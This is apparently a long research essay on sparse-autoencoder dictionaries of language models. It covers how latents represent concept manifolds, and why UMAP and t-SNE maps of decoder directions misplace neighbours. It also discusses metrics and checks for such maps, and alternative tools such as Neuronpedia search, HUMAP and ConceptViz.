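In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one attribute, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week. The activations at layer 19 formed smooth shapes. When the researchers steered the model gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its token probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect the output.

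They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, with no more latents than the manifold needs dimensions.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different stretches and rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole.

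They first tested this on 48 artificial manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and spirals, embedded in 128 dimensions. The latents captured the manifolds best when about four could fire at once. The manifolds shattered when fewer could fire and became diluted when more could.

For Llama, they trained five kinds of autoencoder and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Adding latents continued to improve the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it needed, which indicates dilution. Individual latents still specialised. On the manifold for years, some fired on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s both help to represent 1987, but their decoder directions need not be similar.

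Bhalla and colleagues then compared five ways to group latents, using the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). Decoder cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups, but two measures based on activity separated them well. The first was the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The second was the coupling between two latents in an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. The coupling estimates whether the two tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary.

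The comparison involved only nine latents, and in nine of their 36 pairs both latents belonged to the same manifold. The result shows that a decoder neighbourhood can miss a manifold, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens. The result also limits how much cutting can explain, because cutting a manifold can produce close latents, but its pieces need not all be close.

### Why a shared subspace can contain distant latents

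Suppose three latents have decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first two have a cosine similarity of 0, and the first and third have a similarity of −1, so a neighbourhood search starting from the first would miss both of the others. Yet all three lie in one plane, and they might represent different parts of a circle in that plane.

Subspace clustering groups directions by the plane, or higher-dimensional equivalent, that they share. If u₁ to u_k are unit vectors at right angles that span a subspace, the share of a unit direction w that lies inside it is

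share = (w · u₁)² + (w · u₂)² + … + (w · u_k)²

This share is 1 for all three latents in the example, because squaring removes the minus sign and a plane can contain directions at right angles to each other. The algorithm assigns each direction to the subspace that contains the largest share of it, refits each subspace to the directions assigned to it, and repeats. Small groups should be interpreted with caution, because any three directions fit exactly into some three-dimensional subspace.

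Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to 16,384 decoder directions from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Levinson was looking for triangles and pyramids that might represent the model's uncertainty. For example, the corners of a triangle could stand for first, second and third person, and a point inside it for a mixture of the three. Levinson divided the dictionary into 512 groups and, separately, into 768. From these, Levinson selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 latents whose combined output seemed to fit such a shape. Among random groups with the same distribution of sizes, only three passed the same screening.

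A group of latents can form a triangle simply because each covers a different part of one variable. In that case, the best single latent should predict the next token about as well as position within the triangle does. Levinson compared the two on 50 tokens for each group. Position predicted better in 5 of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and in none of the three random groups. In one group of 26 latents, position had a mean R² of 0.61 near the corners, compared with 0.54 for the best latent.

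The comparison with random groups is weak evidence. If five of the 16 groups pass the prediction test and passing has nothing to do with how the groups were formed, all three random groups will fail about 29 per cent of the time. The random groups were also mostly larger than the real ones, with 17 to 51 latents, and steering did not clearly separate the two kinds. The difference at the screening stage, 13 real groups against three random ones, is better evidence that latents sharing a subspace have some joint structure. The eight real groups that failed the prediction test may be cases of cutting, where one latent already carries most of the information.

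### Structure inherited from text and embeddings

Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder produced clusters of related words without learning to predict text, so co-occurrence in the data can be enough to create meaningful neighbourhoods. Token embeddings could also create them, because related tokens often have similar embeddings, which the model carries into later layers. This may be why GPT-2 Small has a family of latents for compass directions in layer 0 and a cluster of latents for different meanings of "side".

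The text explains only part of this, though. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on a model with shuffled weights, many latents responded to single tokens and most of the others made little sense, so the richer latents of the original dictionary depend on what the model learned. They also point out that the autoencoder gets no information about how later parts of the model use the activations. When a latent's effect on the output fits its meaning, the text alone cannot explain the match.

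Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped for the largest model. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result.

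In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Good labels therefore do not show that a latent reflects a learned computation.

A latent's interpretability score doesn't show whether its neighbours are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting some of their parts to random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, so a latent's neighbours were unrelated to what it came to represent. Another version could still develop meaningful neighbourhoods,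 because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two directions that began at a right angle could then reach a cosine similarity of 0.96.

A map of a control dictionary would test inherited structure more directly. Bricken and colleagues published maps only for the trained model, and in their main results Heap and colleagues compare labels, reconstruction and token ranges, not decoder neighbourhoods. It would be especially useful to map two of Heap and colleagues' random versions, one that keeps the trained token embeddings and one that randomises them too. If related words are neighbours only in the first, their closeness comes from the trained embeddings. A family such as San Francisco landmarks, whose names mostly share no tokens, would be a better test of what the later layers add.

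### What a neighbourhood reveals

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Bricken and colleagues note that several correlated features may form the corners of a manifold, which an autoencoder can split into pieces. Base64 text, for example, has a distinctive format, the model makes similar predictions throughout it, and the autoencoder divides it into separate latents for letters and digits. All three factors could help explain why these latents lie close together.

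The activity of two neighbouring latents helps to show which explanation matters most for that pair. If they seldom fire on the same token and a single latent in a smaller dictionary covers both, the larger dictionary has probably cut one feature into two. If they often fire together, correlated activity is a more likely explanation. If they fire in unrelated texts but promote the same tokens, their shared outputs may explain why they are close. None of these checks rules out inherited structure, because ruling that out requires a control model.

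Two latents lying close together is good evidence that the model's activations in the two cases they represent share a large component, provided that the autoencoder reconstructs both cases well and each latent contributes most of the reconstruction in its own case. It is not evidence that the model treats the cases as separate concepts. The number of latents in a neighbourhood and the boundaries between them depend partly on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty, and can differ between training runs. A large angle between two latents may mean that they represent unrelated concepts or different parts of the same manifold.

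## How much of the picture comes from the projection?

If we keep a dictionary's decoder directions fixed and redraw the map with another algorithm, setting or random seed, any change in the map must come from the projection. Researchers have made many such comparisons with cell, text and image data. Most of the evidence comes from these other kinds of data, because there seems to be no published measurement of how many true neighbours remain neighbours in a flat map of a decoder matrix.

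### What a flat page cannot show

A flat page has room for only three equidistant points, so a map must distort a family of ten equally similar latents, and the error has a minimum size. Suppose the closest two of n points are 1 apart and the farthest two are D apart. Discs of radius ½ around the points do not overlap, and together they fit into a region at most D + 1 across. No region of that width has a larger area than a disc, so n × π/4 is at most π(D + 1)²/4, which gives

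D ≥ √n − 1

When ten equally similar latents are drawn on a two-dimensional map, the farthest pair is at least 2.2 times as far apart as the closest pair. For a hundred latents, the ratio is at least 9. Placing one of the ten latents in the middle and the other nine in a ring around it gives a ratio of 2.9. The middle latent then looks central to the group, even though all ten decoder directions are equally similar to each other.

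Real maps distort distances much more than this. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) studied maps of cells based on the activity of thousands of genes. They selected groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far apart in the original data. Some groups were tight and others were widely spaced, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. In two datasets, flattening increased the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups by a factor of 4 to 200. Eight points alone on a page can be arranged with a ratio of 2.25, so most of the distortion must come from fitting in all the other cells and from the algorithm itself.

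A flat map can't always keep neighbours together, even if it is allowed to get distances wrong. Suppose linked latents must be less than r apart on the page, and unlinked latents at least r apart. This is impossible when a broad latent is linked to six narrower ones that aren't linked to each other. Seen from the broad latent, two of the six must be at an angle of 60 degrees or less, and because both are less than r from the broad latent, they are also less than r from each other.

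Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points. The theorem is about typical random graphs, but the links in a dictionary are not random. Its guaranteed minimum is also low. For 11.7 million points with 14 links each, it is about 2.9, on a scale where a flat page counts as 3. The theorem is a reason to expect errors on large maps, but it can't show how many a particular map has.

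### Neighbour recall and trustworthiness

Neighbour recall measures how many of a latent's true neighbours are still its neighbours on the page:

recall = (number of latents in both N and M) / k

A latent's true neighbours are the k latents with the highest cosine similarity to it, and its recall is the fraction of them that are also among the k points closest to it on the page. Suppose a map shows 1,000 latents and k is 10. If four of a latent's ten true neighbours are among the ten points closest to it on the page, its recall is 0.4. Random positions would give about 0.01, so the map is far better than chance. But a reader who took all ten points for true neighbours would be wrong about six of them.

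The harm depends on how dissimilar the intruders are, which recall does not measure. Trustworthiness does. For a single latent on a map of n latents, it is

T = 1 − 2 / [k(2n − 3k − 1)] × Σ (r − k)

The sum runs over the intruders, and r is an intruder's true rank by cosine similarity. The factor in front makes T equal 0 in the worst case. A map's score is the average over its latents. The table applies the formula to two sets of intruders, both with a recall of 0.4.

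| True ranks of the six intruders | T with 1,000 latents | T with 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 800 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the intruders only just missed being true neighbours. In the second, they may be unrelated to the latent, yet the score for the larger dictionary is 0.98. High trustworthiness on a map of a large dictionary therefore does not guarantee that the points around a latent are related to it. A companion score, continuity, falls when true neighbours end up far from the latent on the map.

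Measured recall is usually low. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. In the example with a recall of 0.4, the two sets share 4 of 16 latents, so the distance is 0.75. In Chari and Pachter's datasets the average distance was consistently above 0.7, which implies an average recall below 0.46. Part of that loss came from an earlier step that reduced the data to a few dozen dimensions. When they compared the flat map only with the output of that step, the average distance was above 0.8, which implies an average recall below 0.33.

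Errors can also be concentrated in a few places. *FADEx* (2026) marks the true neighbours of two points on a layout. The neighbours of the point in a badly distorted area are scattered widely across the page, while those of the point in a well-preserved area are close by. An average for the whole map can hide such differences, so it is more useful to calculate recall for the particular latent being examined.

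### The map keeps the neighbour lists, not the similarities

The formula published for UMAP's loss suggests that a stronger link should bring two points closer together. In practice, the strength of a link has little effect on the distance that UMAP's optimisation works towards. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, traced this to the shortcut of pushing each point away from only a few random points at a time. They calculated the average push between two points that this produces. In the published loss, an unlinked pair has a repulsion weight of 1. With the shortcut, the weight is

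w = (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n

where dᵢ is the total weight of point i's links, m is the number of random points drawn each time, and n is the number of points. For a map of 4,608 latents with the default settings, each d is about 3.9 and m is 5, so w is about 0.004.

With so little repulsion, the ideal similarity on the page for a link of weight p is p / (p + w). Links of weight 1, 0.41 and 0.17 therefore have ideal similarities of 0.996, 0.99 and 0.98. With min_dist at 0.05, all three neighbours would ideally be within 0.1 on the page, whereas the published loss would place the farthest at about 1.8. Stronger links still pull harder when links conflict, but the layout mostly reflects which latents are linked rather than how similar they are.

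Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on cells from a nematode worm by reversing the link weights, so that each cell's most distant neighbour got the strongest link. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 two-dimensional points spread evenly over a broad ring. UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a thin line, even when it started from the correct positions. A thin curve of latents on a map could therefore be a much broader band in decoder space.

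The picture also can't show how strong a cluster is. Suppose every cosine similarity c between two different latents shrank to 0.02c. The cosine distance would change from 1 − c to

1 − 0.02c = 0.98 + 0.02(1 − c)

UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, which removes the 0.98, and then divides by a scale that would also be one-fiftieth of its old value. The link weights would stay the same, and so would the map. A family with similarities of 0.9 would now have similarities of 0.018, about one standard deviation above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but it would look just as tight. A real model may not have enough dimensions for a whole dictionary with such small similarities, but the example shows that we can't infer the size of the similarities within a clump from how tight it looks on the map.

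Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove a similar result for t-SNE, the main alternative to UMAP. Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE layout, so perfectly separated clusters in the layout can come from data with almost no clusters. They altered a dataset of 2,638 blood cells this way, and its t-SNE map was nearly indistinguishable from the original. UMAP also showed the same clusters for both datasets, though in different positions. The order of each cell's neighbours had not changed, so the maps still reflected something real about the data.

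In the same paper, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1 per cent. This was enough to produce strikingly different layouts with both t-SNE and UMAP. Most pairs of latents in a dictionary are also almost equally far apart, because they are nearly at right angles. But the researchers chose the changes to produce these layouts, and ordinary noise may not have the same effect. Kendiukhov's UMAP plots for two cell models were shapeless clouds, so UMAP does not find clusters in every dictionary.

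### What each setting changes

The number of neighbours (n_neighbors) matters most because it decides which latents are linked. Chari and Pachter mapped the same mouse embryo cells with n_neighbors at 5 and at 50. At one setting, some populations seemed to exist only in embryos grown outside the womb, or only in those grown inside it, but this contrast disappeared at the other setting. When they mapped points from a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, the continuous sheet could break into separate islands, depending on the number of neighbours.

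Advice on this setting may not carry over from biology. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) found that neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent of the data can help t-SNE preserve medium-scale structure. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this would be about 164 neighbours. Many families that researchers have described have fewer than 20 members, so most links from a latent in one of these families would lead outside it.

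UMAP's min_dist setting controls how tightly points are packed on the map and does not change the links between latents. If two groups merge when min_dist is raised, the gap between them came only from the packing.

The starting positions affect where the groups end up. Kobak and Linderman's *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) compares runs of both algorithms from random positions with runs from an informative arrangement that a simpler method had calculated from the data. The table shows the results for three cell datasets, in the same order in each column. The first score is the correlation between positions on a map of part of the data and on a map of all of it. The second is the correlation between distances on the map and in the original data.

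| Algorithm and start | Positions reproduced | Distances preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, informative | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 |
| UMAP, random | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 |
| t-SNE, informative | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 |

The points' starting positions usually mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. In a simpler test with 7,000 points from a circle, UMAP recovered the circle when the starting positions were informative but produced a torn, tangled shape when they were random. UMAP mainly pulls close neighbours together and does little to correct the overall arrangement.

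By default, UMAP computes its starting layout from the data, so changing only the random seed is a weak test. Every run starts from much the same layout and can repeat the same mistake. A group is better supported if it stays together across runs that start from different random layouts. Its position relative to other groups may still change from run to run, and if it does, that position carries no information.

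Bricken and colleagues clustered in ten dimensions because a layout with more dimensions can better accommodate conflicting links. But their ten-dimensional layout and their main picture used the same latents, distance measure and number of neighbours, so both used the same links. If a cluster from the ten-dimensional layout appears as a clump in the picture, flattening has not split it, but the match is not independent evidence that the cluster exists in decoder space. Chari and Pachter raise the same objection to software that passes a single neighbour graph to both the clustering and the layout algorithm.

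Gorton made both InceptionV1 maps by projecting first to four dimensions and then to two. The second step could only preserve neighbours that had survived the first. It also used cosine similarity, which depends on the position of the origin, and UMAP's loss does not fix that position. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1. If we move both by −1.5 along each axis, they become (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of −1, although the distance between them is the same. Gorton writes that cosine similarity best preserves high-dimensional structure, but reports no test of this claim. Straight-line distance would be a safer choice for the second step.

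### UMAP, t-SNE, PCA and PaCMAP

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, compared six projection methods on four datasets. t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours. PCA, which shows the data along the two axes of greatest variance, was among the best at preserving distances across the whole dataset. UMAP makes denser clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them, because it pulls neighbours together more strongly. Kobak and Linderman note that t-SNE produces very similar pictures when its attraction is increased, so the extra white space comes from the algorithm.

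One of the four datasets, 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, resembles a dictionary fairly closely. A language model had turned each paragraph into a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as a decoder direction for GPT-2 Small. UMAP separated broad topics clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. Searching for small families of latents is more like looking for those smaller topics, so a t-SNE map is a useful second view.

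PCA gave only a blur for these paragraphs because its two axes captured less than 7 per cent of the variance. It would probably do worse on a dictionary. If the power law that *The Geometry of Concepts* reports for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B held along all 2,304 axes, the first two would capture about 1.5 per cent of the variance. One advantage of PCA is that it never increases distances, so two latents are at least as far apart in decoder space as they are on the map. Latents that overlap on the map may still be very different.

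PaCMAP is a newer algorithm that also pulls together some moderately distant pairs, to keep more of the overall arrangement. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem it addresses with a test in which t-SNE and UMAP flattened a three-dimensional model of a mammoth and broke its connected body into false clusters. A better overall arrangement doesn't guarantee better neighbour recall, though, and all these methods are limited by having only two dimensions.

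The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) finds that t-SNE generally scores higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity. Both scores fell substantially for both methods when the researchers perturbed a dataset of worm cells. In another comparison, the two methods had similar average trustworthiness over repeated samples of the data, but distances varied much more between UMAP layouts than between t-SNE layouts. A good score from a single run therefore doesn't show that the layout is stable.

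### The dispute over these pictures

Chari and Pachter argue that such maps are counter-productive even for exploring data. They wrote a program that arranges cells in any chosen shape, including an elephant, and measured how well its layouts preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15 and 40 per cent of these neighbours, compared with less than 5 per cent for the elephant and PCA. A cell's neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots also predicted its type correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared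 with less than 62 per cent for the other two. t-SNE and UMAP therefore replaced most of a cell's original neighbours, but usually with cells of the same type.

This reply refutes the claim that a UMAP layout is as arbitrary as one shaped like an elephant. But Lause and colleagues agree that UMAP distorts distances and that nobody should use a flat layout for further calculations. The remaining disagreement is about using these layouts to explore data. Chari and Pachter worry that viewers can't tell which patterns are real and will adjust the settings until the picture matches what they expect. De Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's main author Leland McInnes, compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes. They have found things in such maps that they were not looking for, such as clusters of retracted papers, and they recommend testing every such finding by other means.

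The success with cell types may not carry over to latents. A cell type often has hundreds or thousands of members, so a wrong neighbour can easily be of the right type. Each latent in a family of four base64 latents has only three relatives, so at least seven of its ten neighbours on the page must come from outside the family. But a hunch about latents is quick to check, because the decoder matrix gives the exact similarity of any pair. This is a good reason to use the maps to explore a dictionary, as long as the reader has access to the similarities.

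### Which readings are safe?

Two latents that sit side by side on the map are much more likely to be neighbours in decoder space than two chosen at random, especially if they stay together when the projection's settings change. But most of the latents near a given latent on the map may not be its neighbours in decoder space, so each pair needs to be checked. Distance on the map is weaker evidence that two latents are unrelated than closeness is that they are related, because the projection may have separated true neighbours.

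The width of a gap between clusters is almost no guide to how different they are. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the original data. The gap itself can be an error. *EmbedOR* (2025) identifies groups of cells that UMAP separated unnecessarily. Points that belong between two clusters can also end up inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues note that on a map of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear in one parent's cluster. A latent for "the" in physics texts could similarly appear among other latents for "the", with no sign of its link to physics.

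The size and density of a cluster are equally unreliable, because UMAP tends to spread out dense regions and contract sparse ones. Latents in a large, loose patch may therefore be much more similar to each other than latents in a small, tight one.

How crowded the map is around a latent does not show how unusual the latent is. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on financial data in which 50 of 5,050 users were fraudulent and clearly different from the rest. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the others, while PCA mostly kept them apart. UMAP gives every outlier a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, so it could hide an unusual latent in the same way.

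### Evidence from a dictionary

The most direct evidence from a dictionary is a single example. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, mapped Gemma 2 2B latents whose labels matched lists of everyday concepts and academic subjects. Of three latents about music albums, two were true nearest neighbours, but the UMAP layout distorted their closeness. The paper does not report how often this happened, or give any recall or trustworthiness scores.

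Recall for dictionaries could be lower or higher than for cells. Most latents are nearly at right angles to one another, so many have no clear neighbours for a map to preserve. Maps should preserve tight groups better, because their members link mainly to each other. Low recall may also do little harm. If a latent has three neighbours with similarities above 0.6 and hundreds at about 0.2, it hardly matters which of those hundreds appear beside it.

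### How to check a map

A mapmaker can do all of the following with the decoder matrix alone.

1. List the ten true neighbours of every latent that matters to the argument, with their cosine similarities, and print the list beside the picture. Drawing lines from the latent to these neighbours shows at once whether the layout has scattered them. It also helps to give the average similarity of the ten closest points on the page. If the true neighbours average 0.45 and those on the page 0.42, the intruders are nearly as similar as the latents they replaced. If the page neighbours average 0.15, they are not.
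2. Repeat the layout with about ten seeds, using random starting positions for at least half of them. For each group, record how often its members stay together and, separately, how often it lies next to the same other groups.
3. Change one setting at a time, for example with n_neighbors at 5, 15 and 50 and min_dist at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and make one t-SNE map. Report all the settings tried, including those that gave a less appealing picture.
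4. Map a random control with the same number of vectors, the same dimensions and the same settings. Evenly spread random vectors are too easy a comparison, because real decoder directions vary more along some axes than others. A better control draws random vectors with the same average and the same variation along each axis as the real dictionary, then scales them to length 1. If the control has clumps as tight and as numerous as the real map, the clumps are not evidence of families.

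The results of the first step should take priority over those of the other steps. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are close in decoder space even if every layout separates them. If their similarity is no higher than that of an average pair in the dictionary, they are not close, even if they appear together in all ten runs.

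## What can be used in place of a single flat map?

A flat map puts some latents next to the wrong neighbours, crowds thousands of points onto one page and gives newcomers no obvious place to start. No alternative solves all of these problems. A ranked list has no layout, so it can't misplace latents. Smaller or nested maps reduce the crowding, and search tools let people start from a word or a passage of text.

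### Ranked lists and text search

Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts dictionaries for dozens of models, shows the most similar latents on a latent's page. Its Inference Server can also return such a list for any latent or for a vector that the user supplies. Someone without a starting latent could, for example, subtract the model's average activation on open messages from its average on secretive ones and look up the latents closest to the result. But each list covers a single dictionary, so a search from a latent in layer 12 will not find its counterpart in layer 20.

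A text search on Neuronpedia starts from a word, compares it with the automatic labels of about 50 million latents and other vectors, and returns those whose labels are closest in meaning. The results depend on the quality of the labels, and Neuronpedia warned in its launch announcement that its first ones were not very good yet. One latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has three labels, each from a different language model: "words related to secrecy and hidden information", "Following 'Secret'" and "secret societies and services". The token that this latent promotes most is "arial", which would turn "Secret" into "Secretarial", so the second label may be the most accurate.

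A latent in layer 12 seems to do something different. Its Neuronpedia label is about secrecy and secretive organisations, and the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "secret". A search for "secrecy" could return both latents without showing this difference. It could also return a latent from an older Gemma model whose Neuronpedia label says it responds to references to a book called *The Secret*.

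People can also enter a text, and Neuronpedia runs it through the model to find the latents most active on it. This search needs no labels, but it can still return word matches. An example in Neuronpedia's documentation uses a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the search considers only the words in the title, the top result is a latent that fires on "Great".

*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer version that lists the top latents for each token, in one dictionary at a time. Lin, who created Neuronpedia, typed in several words beginning with z and found a latent that seemed to respond to them. The latent then fired on all 427 words beginning with z in a Scrabble list. Lin reports no test on words beginning with other letters, so we can't tell whether the latent responds only to z.

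### A map of chosen concepts

Yan and colleagues reduce crowding by leaving most latents out. The user loads a list of concepts into their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, which fetches the latents whose automatic labels are close to those concepts in meaning (a text similarity above 0.5 by default). They tried it on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for each of the model's 26 layers. They used two lists, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and one of 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines.

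The tool shows the selected latents in two views side by side, a UMAP layout and a graph made with the ball mapper algorithm. Ball mapper picks some latents as centres and draws a ball around each one in the original space, until every latent lies in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and the algorithm links two nodes if their balls share a latent. For example, four latents might lie in one plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with a ball radius of 0.2 in cosine distance, or about 37 degrees. A ball around the second latent contains the first three, and a ball around the fourth contains the last two. Both balls contain the third latent, so the graph has two linked nodes.

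The balls and links come from the original distances, so flattening cannot distort them. But two latents in the same ball are guaranteed only to be close to its centre. If each has a cosine similarity of c to the centre, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2c² − 1. With a radius of 0.2, c is at least 0.8, so they could have a similarity of only 0.28. With a radius of 0.3, they could be at a right angle.

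By default, the tool takes its first radius from the distribution of all distances, then shrinks it by a tenth at a time until no node holds more than five latents. This keeps the nodes readable but splits any family of more than five latents. For instance, the 17 latents for compass directions in GPT-2 Small would need at least four nodes.

In many layers, a search for "fox" found latents for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour in the same node was a latent for wolves. The Fox News latents may keep part of the animal's meaning, much as legal immunity appeared near biological immunity on Anthropic's map. Another node held latents for sugar, honey and bees, on the boundary between food and animals. A chain of overlapping nodes connected mathematics to computer science. Each step in such a chain is short, but the latents at its ends can be almost unrelated. Yan and colleagues do not compare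 the chain from mathematics to computer science with chains between unrelated subjects.

The two views differed in the middle layers. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed one dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle and a more unified structure later on. Ball mapper showed many smaller clusters in the middle. Yan and colleagues interpret the smaller clusters as detail that UMAP missed. They may be right, but the limit of five latents per node also tends to break the graph into pieces.

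Selecting latents by label excludes any latent with a vague or mistaken label from both views, even if its direction is almost identical to that of an included latent.

### Nested levels

HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, keeps all the points but shows only some of them at first. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, build the levels from the bottom up:

1. HUMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and weights the links with UMAP's formula.
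2. It starts ten random walks of ten steps from every point, favouring strong links. The points where most walks end become landmarks, which make up the next level. The user decides how many landmarks to keep.
3. It starts more walks from the other points and records which landmarks they reach. Two landmarks are similar if walks from many of the same points reach both. If they share 8 points and the largest set for any landmark has 40, their similarity is 8/40, or 0.2.
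4. It converts these similarities into link weights and repeats the process for the next level.

Each landmark stands for a region of the level below. When the user selects some landmarks, HUMAP lays out all the points in their regions. The landmarks start from their old positions and move only about a hundredth as far as they otherwise would, so the new map resembles the old one. By contrast, zooming in with ordinary UMAP by mapping a subset again can rearrange everything.

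HUMAP normally assigns a point to the region of a neighbouring landmark, or to the region of another neighbour. If an isolated point has neither option, HUMAP follows the links until it reaches a landmark and puts the point there. An unusual latent could therefore end up under a landmark that has little to do with it.

The HUMAP paper reports fidelity scores for images, cells and artificial data. One score is the rank correlation between distances along the links in the original data and distances on the page. At the top level, HUMAP scored higher than UMAP on handwritten digits, but its lead on pictures of clothing was not statistically significant. Holding the landmarks in place lowered the score for the full datasets. On the cell data, HUMAP kept far fewer of each point's neighbours than HSNE, a hierarchical method related to t-SNE.

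Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, apply HUMAP to 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open language model. Their tool, Concept Explorer, maps text labels for the latents rather than their decoder directions. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from the 16 contexts that activated the latent most, another model turned the labels into vectors, and HUMAP arranged those vectors. Latents with similar labels are neighbours on this map, whatever the angle between their decoder directions, so the map can't provide evidence that related latents lie close together in decoder space.

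In one example, a landmark for markers and symbols had a region of 20 latents. Opening the region showed separate groups for programming tokens, placeholders and list separators. Some of this structure may come from the labelling. Each active token was in double angle brackets in the instructions to GPT-5 mini, and several of its labels describe the brackets as part of the text that activates the latent.

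The size of a region depends on how many labels are alike, not on how often the latents fire, yet Marcílio-Jr and Eler also treat a small region as a sign of a rare concept. They report no fidelity scores for the SmolLM2 map, so it is unclear how well the map preserves even the similarities between labels.

### From a typed concept to a test

None of these maps shows whether a latent does what its label suggests. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts with a concept the user types in and ends with a test on the model.

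ConceptViz first helps the user choose a dictionary. It compares the concept with the labels in 26 dictionaries, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels. At each cut-off, it ranks the dictionaries by how many of these labels they contain, then averages the three ranks. A dictionary ranked third, second and first (average 2) therefore beats one ranked first, fifth and sixth (average 4). This favours dictionaries that divide a concept among many latents over those with a single close match.

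The user then browses the chosen dictionary on a UMAP map, with clusters at three levels of detail. This map, like Concept Explorer's, arranges labels rather than decoder directions. For any latent, the user can read the texts that activate it, try new texts, and steer the model with the latent's decoder direction.

In the first of two cases that Li and colleagues describe, an expert searched for "plant", chose the dictionary for layer 4 and found a latent labelled as being about plants. One of the texts that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the latent seemed to respond to the word as well as to botany. When the expert raised the latent's activity, the model continued a sentence about a garden with more plants. When the expert suppressed it, the model wrote about the surroundings and feelings instead.

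In the second case, an expert found a superhero latent in layer 11 and looked for others that were active on names such as Superman and Batman. One of them fired on unrelated topics. Another was close to the first latent on the map, and fired for Harry Potter but not for Hercules. The expert concluded that this latent covers characters from entertainment franchises, while the first covers heroes in general. The map helped the expert choose which latent to examine, but the expert had to type in examples to see how it differed from the first.

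### What would a search for "secrecy" return?

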